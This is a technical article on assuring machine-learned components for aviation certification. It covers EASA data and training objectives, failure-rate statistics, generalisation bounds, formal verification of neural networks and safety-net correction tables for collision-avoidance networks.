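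For the final evaluation of performance, EASA settles for "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". The list contains 166 pairs of values, such as fog with dusk. A few dozen well-chosen images could include every pair but might still omit fog at dusk from 15 metres. That sort of combination could cause a detector to fail even if it handles each condition separately.

Completeness can also conflict with representativeness, which EASA defines as independent sampling from the possible inputs according to the right distribution. For example, it almost never snows in San Diego, so a data set that matched real operations there would contain practically no images of snow. A complete data set must include such images, which a simulator can easily supply.

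The mix of conditions in the test images can determine whether a network passes. Suppose a network finds 80% of signs in snow and 98% in other weather. It would score 93.5% if a quarter of the test images showed snow, and 97.8% if only 1% did. The runway team's pass mark was 95%, so the same network could fail the first test and pass the second. Reporting a separate score for each condition shows the weakness, but someone then has to decide whether 80% in snow is acceptable.

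### Preparing and separating the data

Many of the data requirements are easy to audit. A developer can record where each image came from, its resolution, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. EASA also expects written rules for labelling. The rules might specify how much of a sign a lorry can hide before labellers should ignore the sign. A second labeller can then relabel a sample, and the developer can count the disagreements.

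Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with the data requirements it satisfied. Their tool used the tags to produce a table linking images to requirements and a chart of how many images covered each requirement. An auditor could start from "fog" and find the foggy images, or start from an image and find the reason for including it. This gives the data the two-way traceability that the network's parameters lack. The team also versioned the images with a tool that stores the large files on a server and tracks small text references to them in ordinary version control.

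Developers then divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set for the final check. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other two.

A program can confirm in seconds that no file appears in both the training and test data. But video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical even though they are separate files, so a network that has memorised one will probably get the other right. The developer could split the data by frame, by taxi run or by airport. All three splits would satisfy the same checklist item, but only splitting by airport would show how the network handles an airport it has never seen.

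EASA also says that the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, since that model can generate the correct output for any input. The runway team relied mostly on simulators.

### Training and testing the model

EASA expects developers to record choices before training starts, such as the type of network, how they set its starting parameters and which error the training should reduce. They must also show that the training process is reproducible and confirm that the system cannot continue learning in service. Another objective requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model may perform on new data from its domain than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose to use for large networks.

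These records can be complete even when the model is bad. They are still useful, because an engineer investigating a missed sign can use them to look up the exact data and settings and repeat the training.

EASA's objectives include separate post-training checks for several properties that a single accuracy score would combine. Developers test the stability of training by making small changes, such as replacing some images or starting from different random parameters, and comparing the resulting models. They test the stability of the finished model by changing its inputs slightly, as sensor noise would. They test robustness under harder conditions, including inputs at the edges of the ODD, inputs outside it and inputs chosen to mislead the model.

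For the sign detector, a stability test might add camera noise to 1,000 test images and count how many answers change. If 12 change, the detector passes only if the limit in the requirements is at least 12. EASA leaves developers to define and document acceptable levels. An auditor can easily check the result against the limit, but also needs to ask how the limit was chosen, because the test can't show that the detector is stable enough if the developer set the limit after seeing the result.

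The runway team's second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test data, which may mean that the network was excellent or that the test was easy. Dmitriev and colleagues left further work on stability, robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs to later studies, so the score does not show that the network meets those objectives.

If developers look at the test images a network got wrong, add similar images to the training set and retrain, they have used the test set to design the network. The test images then no longer represent the thousands of others they stood for, so a better score on them may be a poor guide to performance on new images. EASA warns that going back a step in this way may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers need a new, independent one. By contrast, testers of ordinary software can rerun the same test after a correction because it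 checks a written rule.

### Moving the model to the aircraft computer

The trained model usually cannot run on an aircraft without changes. It is stored in the training software's format and may need a far more powerful computer than the aircraft has. Engineers remove the parts used only for training, convert the rest and compile it for the aircraft's hardware. They may also store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

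Each change can alter the results. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so adding 1 to 127 goes out of range. The order of addition also matters when a computer rounds its results, and a network performs millions of such additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

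*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes two laborious ways to check that a trained model still works as intended on the aircraft computer. Engineers can repeat the whole verification on that computer, or they can work out exactly how the training software performs every calculation and reproduce it. They have to redo the second method whenever the training software changes.

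They propose a third method, which relies on an intermediate document from the draft standard called the machine learning model description. It lists every operation in the network, how the operations connect and the frozen parameters, and leaves out anything that concerns only training. The description can fix the calculation at four levels of detail:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
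| SL0 | The mathematics, with ideal real numbers |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials |
| SL3 | Which parts of the processor perform each operation, so that the results match bit for bit |

More detail makes the aircraft version follow the trained model more closely, but it costs more to specify and implement. To decide how much they need, engineers can calculate an error budget. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the aircraft version's answer. Then

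|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

The aircraft version's error can be no larger than the trained model's error plus the difference between their outputs. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a sign and its error must not exceed 1 metre. If the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.9 metres, conversion may change any answer by up to 0.1 metres. If the largest error is already 1 metre, the two versions' outputs must match exactly.

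Small changes in a classifier's scores can alter its choice only when the top scores are close. If conversion moves each score by at most ε, the top class stays the same whenever it leads the next by more than 2ε. Suppose the trained model classifies 970 of 1,000 test images correctly, and in four of those the lead is 2ε or less. The aircraft version will then classify at least 966 of the images correctly, which is above a pass mark of 95%.

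Valot and colleagues define these differences over the inputs in a data set, so a match on 1,000 images doesn't rule out a larger difference on another image unless engineers can also bound the difference there. The method also preserves the model's faults. For example, if the network relies on green grass to find signs, a perfectly converted version will too.

Conventional software assurance suits this half of the W well because the model description defines a right answer for every input, which the sign detector lacked. A programmer can write code from the description, and a tester can check each operation separately. EASA therefore expects developers to apply the existing software and hardware standards here, with some additions. One gap is that the existing guidance does not cover internal timing and interference in graphics processors and similar chips, which can run networks quickly.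 EASA also expects developers to return to the earlier verification of the trained model when they make changes that alter its behaviour, such as removing some of its connections.

The final tests take place on the aircraft computer, first with the component alone and then with the surrounding equipment, including the sensors. The sensors matter because a different camera can introduce errors that were absent from the training images. The classifier in Dmitriev and colleagues' case study illustrates the first V much better than the second, because they left out the camera and its image processing and tested the networks as models, not as code on aircraft hardware.

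### How the runway team argued for level C

The team had met level D by reviewing its written requirements and training images and testing the network against them. Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements, and these are much harder to meet because people can't interpret the network's parameters.

The team responded by adding a second network, which has 50 layers in its main part instead of 19 and finds signs in two stages instead of one. A different person developed it, using Python instead of MATLAB and images from a different flight simulator. The requirements also specify different hardware and different verifiers for the two networks. A monitor compares the outputs and marks the result invalid if the networks disagree on the type of sign or differ too much on its position. Dmitriev and colleagues argued that each network then needs to meet only level D for the system to meet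 level C.

They analysed 23 objectives from DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development that apply at level C but not at level D. By their count, they met 14 directly and four by testing the model instead of the final code. They justified the other five by the two-network design. Their detailed analysis gives that justification for only four of the five:

- identifying derived low-level requirements
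- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- showing that tests cover the low-level requirements
- statement coverage

They write that ordinary methods would work for the last of the 23, which covers how parts of the program exchange data and control, but that they left such code-level checks out of the study.

The two-network design does not satisfy the four objectives in the list. It might make missing them tolerable, but only if the networks rarely make the same mistake. That was not true of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. Dmitriev and colleagues took more care than most to keep their networks different, but they measured how closely the networks agreed rather than how often both were wrong.

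The team measured agreement between the two boxes by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover, which gives a score from 0 for boxes that don't touch to 1 for identical boxes. The average was 0.66, and the team set the monitor's minimum score at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. If two boxes have the same size and one sits half a width to the side of the other, they score 0.33 and pass. That may be harmless when the system only needs to know which sign is ahead, but the team gave no safety reason for the minimum.

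A missed sign is more serious. If both networks miss a "do not enter" sign, they agree, so the monitor doesn't reject the output. If only one misses it, the monitor invalidates the output and the aircraft doesn't brake automatically, but the pilot may at least know that the system is unavailable.

### Complete compared with what?

Both networks also had to satisfy the same list of image requirements, so using two simulators and two programmers could not protect against omissions from that list. The list omits night, possibly as a deliberate limit, since EASA allows an ODD to be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft operates. If so, the aircraft needs a way to stop the crew from relying on the detector after dark. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask early on, "What should the system not be used for?"

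The list also has no entry for a wet or dirty lens, and nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate. If the team filled all 1,296 boxes with images taken through a clean lens, the data set would be 100% complete. If a reviewer then added a line for the lens, with the values clean, wet and dirty, the ODD would have 3,888 boxes and the same images would fill only a third of them, although the network would not have changed. The original 100% measured how much of the list the images covered, but nobody had checked how well the list matched conditions at an airport.

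EASA's objectives provide some protection by requiring specialists to review the ODD for correctness and completeness, and developers to reassess it near the end of the process. But EASA writes that assessing the completeness of data usually takes extensive expert judgement, and that it is impossible to codify every background an image might have. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that there is no regulatory guidance yet on which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives for the ODD. Two competent teams could therefore list different parameters for the same detector, and each could report complete data. Either list would have to summarise the visible world in a few parameters, and the network may respond to any of the thousands of details left out.

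The best remedy is probably to collect data without relying on the list. If developers record images at random from real taxiing aircraft, some will show wet lenses, snow-covered grass and half-hidden signs, whether or not anyone thought of them. A simulator produces only what someone has programmed into it. Random recordings also have gaps, because developers must make most of them before the system enters service, using a few aircraft at a limited number of airports. They will also include very few examples of anything rare. Developers therefore still need the list to make sure they look for known difficulties, along with the recordings to find what it missed.

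## How much can test data prove about a learned component's failure rate?

Aviation sets no limit on how often ordinary software may be wrong, because it treats each wrong output as a fault to remove. But a sign detector can miss some signs and still pass its tests, so somebody has to choose a limit and show that the network stays within it.

A record of how the developers worked can't by itself show a learned component's failure rate, because a well-run project can produce a network that is wrong once in a hundred images or once in a million. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects learned components to need both the probability targets used for hardware and the assurance levels used for software. EASA has proposed linking the targets to measures of a model's performance, but Pai found no guidance on how to derive one from the other.

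A failure rate may seem an odd property for a frozen model, which always gives the same answer to the same image. The chance lies in which images the aircraft meets. Let Pr(x) be the probability that image x occurs in service, and let e(x) be 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure probability is then the sum over all possible images:

P(wrong) = Σ e(x) × Pr(x)

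Freezing the model keeps every e(x) constant, but Pr(x) depends on the airports, the weather and the season. The same network can therefore have different failure rates at different airlines.

### Frames and encounters

Suppose a camera used to detect other aircraft takes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the network is correct on 99.9% of them. It is then wrong on about 36 frames an hour. If each error counted as a failure, meeting a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would require an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame, which is 3.6 million times lower.

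One wrong frame rarely matters, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later. Suppose, then, that the system fails only when ten frames in a row are wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of this for any given ten frames would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is too rare for any fleet to see. But if the errors are fully correlated, the network gets either every frame of an encounter right or every frame wrong, and it misses one aircraft in a thousand. With one encounter an hour, the failure rate is a hundred times the target.

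A test of 1,000 encounters lasting ten seconds each might give 100,000 frames, 100 of them wrong. If those 100 errors are spread over 100 encounters, the system never fails. If they all come from one encounter, the system missed that aircraft the whole time. Frame accuracy is 99.9% in both cases, so a developer has to count encounters to distinguish them. A faster camera would add frames without adding any encounters.

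The 3/T bound for failure-free testing also applies to counts of encounters. If a system handles n independent encounters without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n per encounter at 95% confidence. At one encounter an hour, showing that the system meets the target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would take about 300,000 independent encounters without a failure.

### A million images from a few runways

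Real errors lie somewhere between the two extremes. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports how long errors stay correlated in a network that works out an aircraft's position from images of the runway. Averaged over the approaches in the training data, two images had to be about 2.7 to 3.5 seconds apart for their errors to count as uncorrelated. On one approach outside the training data, the figure for one of the network's estimates was 6 seconds. At ten frames a second, ten wrong frames in a row take only one second, so a calculation that treats them as independent could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

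Correlation between images also reduces the effective size of a test set. To illustrate what a performance guarantee might look like, Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a test set of one million images. Collecting them at six frames a second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. If images must be 3.5 seconds apart to be uncorrelated, those 46 hours provide about 48,000 uncorrelated images. If an approach lasts 70 seconds, the same 46 hours cover about 2,400 approaches.

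Even approaches aren't fully independent when they share a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased, most likely for lack of training data. Another hundred approaches to that runway would have measured the bias more precisely but shown little about the network's errors on an unfamiliar runway. The most relevant sample size for a system meant to land anywhere may therefore be the number of runways tested.

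Their example also shows that a tight guarantee on a network's average error doesn't rule out the rare large errors that make a landing system dangerous. The guarantee fixes the average error to within about 0.03 of the standard deviation that the network predicts. The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that the fit was poorest at the extremes.

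The flight tests were much smaller, with 18 approaches in Florida. The system temporarily lost its guidance on two of them. Even 18 approaches without a failure would only have shown, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about one in six approaches.

### From a safety target to a pass mark

Developers still need a pass mark for individual images, because they can test the network against it early and make improvements. Pai's method derives one from the safety target. The example is a version of the runway sign detector, used in a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The pilot is still expected to see the sign, so a missing alert counts as a "minor" failure. An earlier safety assessment allowed the detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed alerts per flight and halved this, assuming that a flight meets two such signs on average. The detector may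 therefore miss one sign in 5,000.

The camera has little time to find each sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts for three seconds, and another 20 metres while braking hard. If the camera must be able to detect the sign from 85 metres away, about 19 metres remain for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, the camera can take 12 in that time, the number Pai uses.

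The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails after 7 or more misses. If p is the chance of a miss on each image, and the misses are independent, the chance of failing to confirm the sign is

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which brings the chance of no alert down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

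A network that misses one image in ten can be part of a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. The network could miss almost 18% of images if the system required 5 detections, but only about 9% if it required 7. Requiring fewer detections would presumably produce more false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that misses on different images are independent. If the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none of them, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent and says that the formula can be used to set requirements but not to verify them. Pai also argues that the requirements remain valid because random errors are a middle case between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. But a network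 can meet the 10% figure and still fail far more often than the formula predicts, so meeting it does not show that the system meets the original limit. Pai keeps that limit as a separate requirement, and developers have to test the detector against it with realistic sequences of images.

Pai also calculates how many test images the 10% requirement needs, using a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test images,

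P(|true miss rate − measured miss rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two rates. Pai sets it at 0.012, half the distance between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and allows a 0.1% chance of a larger difference. Solving for n gives 26,393 images.

To make those images independent, a developer might take one from each encounter with a sign, which would require 26,393 encounters. Testing the alert directly takes a similar number of encounters. Showing that it meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes 15,000 encounters without a missed alert at 95% confidence, or about 34,500 at Pai's 99.9%. The direct test is more convincing because it doesn't assume anything about how errors within an encounter are related. It is also feasible for a "minor" failure, though a detector that only just met the limit would usually fail the test.

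### Bounds that depend on the size of the model

Developers could do much less testing if the training images also counted as evidence, because there are far more of them than test images and the network's error rate on them is already known. But that rate usually underestimates the error rate on new images, because training has adjusted the parameters to fit the training images. The generalisation bounds in EASA's objectives are theorems that correct for this underestimate.

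The correction depends on how many models the training could have produced. If one person tosses a coin ten times and gets ten heads, the coin is probably unfair. If 1,000 people do this with fair coins, one of them will quite likely get ten heads by luck. Similarly, training that can choose among more models is more likely to find one that fits the training images by luck. One standard bound expresses this as

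R ≤ R_train + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

R is the model's true error rate, R_train is its error rate on n independent training images, and M is the number of models that training could have produced. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever of those models training produces.

If a network has k parameters and the computer stores each as one of 256 values, then M is 256ᵏ. With one million training images and δ set at 0.001, the bound gives very different results for a tiny network and a large one:

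| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 | 10 million |
| ln M | About 555 | About 55 million |
| Amount added to the training error | 1.7 percentage points | 527 percentage points |
| Images needed to bring that amount below 100 points | About 280 | About 28 million |

If the small network made no errors on the training images, it will probably be wrong on no more than 1.7% of new ones. The large network's bound is 527%, which mathematicians call vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Even the 1.7% bound is too loose for many purposes, since it is 85 times Pai's limit for missed signs.

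A network can perform well even when its bound is vacuous. Balduzzi and colleagues note that networks with many layers usually have more parameters than training examples, yet generalise very well in practice. The bound has to cover every model that training might have produced, including ones that memorised the training images. Researchers have found tighter bounds, for example by showing that a trained network can be compressed into a much shorter description, which leaves fewer possible models to cover. But for one network that classified about 65% of held-out photographs correctly, such a bound guaranteed an accuracy of only a little over 5%.

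These results shaped the advice from EASA's work with Daedalean. Their first joint report, in 2020, reviewed bounds based on the model's complexity and on separate test data. Balduzzi and colleagues built on that report and recommended using test data for the performance guarantee, and complexity bounds only to help spot models too elaborate for their training data. When developers test a single finished model on fresh data, M is 1 and the number of parameters no longer matters. However, they need a large test set, and they can't tell from a good score why the model generalises.

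EASA was also counting on a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to suggest ways of meeting its objectives. In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues calculated several bounds for networks that transcribe air traffic control speech, find damage on aircraft and advise drones on avoiding collisions. For moderately sized networks, some bounds were precise enough to add confidence in the test results. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive. On some measures based on the size of a network's parameters, networks with better values generalised worse.

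Galibert and colleagues also questioned what a figure such as 95% accuracy means when the distribution of the errors is unknown. For the damage detector, it matters a great deal whether the missed 5% are shallow dents of every kind or every lightning strike. They recommended supplementing the bounds with error analysis, statistical tests and simulation.

### When service differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. Cima and colleagues call this match an essential prerequisite for any guarantee about new data. The mix of conditions in service can change after approval, and this can change the failure rate even if the network stays the same, just as the share of snowy images affects a test score. If the sign detector misses one sign in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 100 in low sun, an increase in low-sun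 encounters from 1% to 5% raises its overall failure rate from just within Pai's limit to three times the limit.

Reporting a separate failure rate for each condition lets anyone recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of conditions. Pai suggests describing the operational design domain carefully and stating how long the distribution should stay stable. These remedies depend on knowing which conditions matter. MLEAP's researchers tried a range of methods for checking whether data are complete and representative, and found that none could isolate even some of the factors involved without expert analysis.

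The aircraft can also reject images that look unfamiliar. Balduzzi and colleagues tested such a filter on images that another part of their system had wrongly identified as runways. It worked well but accepted some false runways and rejected some real ones that were very near, very distant or hard to see. The test used mistakes that had already occurred in flight, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle a kind of image that nobody had collected.

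Rare conditions are a problem even if the distribution never changes. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of a landing aircraft into 1,000 boxes and had data for about 700 of them. Most of the empty boxes were dangerous positions, such as close to the runway but far off to one side, where people don't want to fly just to take photographs. A landing system may be most useful to a pilot who has ended up in one of these positions.

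Developers can test a rare condition with far fewer encounters if they stage it. Suppose that glare on a wet lens affects one encounter in 1,000. A developer would need about 30,000 natural encounters to collect 30 examples, but could stage 30 in one wet morning. If the detector finds the sign in all 30, its miss rate in glare is below about 10%. Glare then adds at most about 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻⁴, to the overall miss rate, which is half of Pai's limit. This calculation requires a reliable estimate of how often glare occurs and staged encounters that resemble natural ones.

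It also needs someone to think of glare. If the detector always fails in a condition that nobody has listed, and that condition occurs once in 5,000 encounters, those failures alone reach the limit. A random sample of 15,000 encounters would still have a 5% chance of missing that condition entirely.

Developers can also invalidate a test set by using it to choose between models, even if they never retrain on its errors. If they test 100 models and keep the best, some of its advantage is probably luck, just as one of 1,000 people tossing coins may get ten heads in a row. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set. If the developers choose all 100 models before seeing any results, correcting for this effect takes relatively few extra images. Pai's 26,393 images would become about 42,400.

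The test requires more images if each result influences the next model. Even if the developers learn only "pass" or "fail" each time, 100 rounds allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of results, each of which could lead to a different model. The same calculation then requires about 267,000 images. If the developers can look at individual errors, the number of possible models becomes so large that the bound is useless. A separate team could hold the test images, tell the developers only whether each model passed, and limit the number of attempts.

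Simulated images could supply the missing data, including images for the dangerous positions. Balduzzi and colleagues generated some, but their analysis of data coverage didn't include the effect of the "domain gap", the difference between simulated and real images. A network might do well on a simulator's clean edges and even lighting but worse on real concrete. Developers can measure the gap by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing the network's answers on each pair. If 1,000 independent pairs show no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 15 times Pai's limit for missed signs. More simulated images alone would not reduce that uncertainty, because each comparison needs a real scene.

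Simulation is better suited to testing the parts of the system that follow the network. Balduzzi and colleagues drew random errors from the distribution they had measured and fed them to the conventional software that smooths the position estimates, so they could simulate many landing approaches without images. They treated the errors in successive frames as independent, although they had measured correlations lasting about three seconds, and noted that a model of the correlation could be added. Without one, the smoothing software looks better than it is, because averaging removes independent errors much more effectively than an error that persists for several seconds.

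## Can mathematical proof or a conventional backup supply the missing assurance?

For the strictest safety targets, developers can't collect enough independent test data, and a record of careful training doesn't make up for the shortage. They can try to rely less on both by proving that a network never breaks a particular rule, or by surrounding it with conventional software that limits the harm from a wrong answer.

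### How a verifier works

A network verifier is a program that takes a frozen network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It searches for either a proof that no input in the set breaks the property or an input that does, and sometimes runs out of time before finding either. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody thought of trying.

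A network with two units is enough to show the method. Let x be an aircraft's distance in metres to the right of a taxiway's centre line, with negative values on the left. The network computes how strongly to steer back:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

The property is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier first calculates that a and b must each lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that a and b can't both be 1 at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the output equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9 instead, the verifier would return a counterexample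 such as x = 0.95.

In the worst case, a verifier would have to check every pattern of units switched on and off separately. Verifiers are practical only because they can skip most of these patterns. If the bounds show that a unit stays on for the whole set of inputs, the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into "on" and "off" cases for that unit. Each split it does make tightens the bounds on other units.

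### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's inputs are the position of another aircraft (the "intruder"), how both aircraft are moving, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

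Engineers had worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of separation. Each network had 300 units, and all 45 networks together took up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier evidence for the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

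Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
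| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

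The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than necessary. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the original table. The plan was to retrain the network, which would mean repeating every proof about it.

The proofs also cover only what the properties describe, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers. Developers can widen the properties, but the time needed for a proof rises quickly. On one network, proving that the advice stayed the same throughout a small region around a chosen situation took six seconds, while a region ten times as wide in each direction took four hours.

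### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose, much like the verifier in the two-unit example.

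In 2017, checking the first property of the ACAS Xu networks took 110 hours. The networks are now a standard benchmark, and competition organisers allowed six hours for a set of 186 problems on them, an average of less than two minutes each.

The competition also included a picture classifier with 138 million parameters. The verification problems for this network ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 of the picture's colour values. But this doesn't show that verifiers can handle large networks in general, because the sets of inputs are small and the organisers or contestants often simplify the networks. For example, the two vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image recognition, had only two and three layers and correctly classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures.

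A developer also has to ask whether the verifier's answers are correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One of the tools, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling, and if it finds none, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so they aren't proofs. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. A company that wanted to replace some of its tests with a verifier's answers would have to qualify the verifier as a tool, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

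Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers use ideal real numbers in their proofs, while an aircraft computer rounds its results. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their verifier also used rounded arithmetic, so they could not fully guarantee its answers. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules this year because a small rounding tolerance could let two contradictory answers both count as correct. Developers can address part of the problem by proving that the right advisory wins by a wider margin than rounding could erase.

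### Why "never miss a runway" is hard to prove

Katz and colleagues could write their properties as limits on distances, angles and speeds. But to prove that a network never misses a runway, a developer would have to give the verifier the set of all images that contain a runway, and nobody knows how to describe that set in terms of pixels. A description that included every runway in rain, glare and shadow, and excluded every road, would itself be a perfect runway detector, so the developer would no longer need the network.

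Researchers usually prove something much narrower about images. They take one picture with a known answer and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. If each colour value can stay the same or move one step up or down, an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size that the runway sign classifier uses, has about 10^23,451 possible versions. A proof can cover all of them, which no test could do. But if the aircraft moves a metre closer to a sign, some pixels change from green grass to yellow paint, which is far more than one step. The proof doesn't cover the new picture, even though a person would barely notice the difference.

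One way around this is to state the property in terms of the aircraft's position. A taxiing problem in the competition joins two networks. The first draws an image of the taxiway from four numbers, two for the aircraft's sideways position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. The second steers using that image. A verifier can then check the steering for every position within a range. However, the proof covers only images that the first network can draw, and that network is also a product of training. If it never draws the view through a wet lens, the proof doesn't cover that condition.

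Another option is to simplify the images. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The paper uses an existing network. Its creators wanted to analyse it with a verifier, so they shrank each greyscale image from 128 by 256 pixels to 8 by 16, leaving one number for every 256 original pixels. This makes the network much easier to verify, but it discards detail that might matter. Even the version trained on all lighting conditions had an average squared error four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. A developer would also still have to specify which sets of 128 numbers can come from an image of a runway.

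Proof works better when the inputs are measurements whose meaning engineers understand. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace contributed another problem to the competition, in which a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. One kind of property requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when the readings change, and another requires it to stay within a given range for certain readings. Engineers can write both without describing what anything looks like. But the first kind applies only near recorded readings, so it isn't a complete specification.

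### Correcting every known error

Developers who have a complete table of right answers can store a correction wherever the network disagrees with the table, so they don't have to choose a few properties. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, tested this on simplified versions of two collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

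The researchers trained each network on every point in its table. They kept no data back for testing, because the aim was to memorise the table and there were no unseen cases. In flight, the system would round the situation to the nearest point in the table and use the stored correction for that point, or the network's answer if there was no correction. The network and its corrections together form a "safety net".

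| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the right answer at every point in the table. This guarantee is much stronger than the generalisation bounds that EASA requests. It also doesn't depend on how well the network was trained, because a worse network just needs more corrections, up to one for every point if it is always wrong. All of the assurance comes from the table, and the network is there to save memory.

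It is less clear that the approach saves memory. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based version of the real system would need, but their simplified systems have far fewer points. If developers stored only the right advisory for each point, using one byte and a fixed order, the two tables would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets. The researchers estimate that more efficient storage could reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but developers could also pack the plain table more tightly.

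The method might be worthwhile for a full-size system, where the researchers estimate that each network for turns would have to cover about 1.2 billion points. Even a table with one byte per point would be too big for a flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. They also expect that a full-size system would need a considerably larger safety net than theirs, and they haven't built one. They have shown that the method gives correct answers, but not yet that it is better than a compact table.

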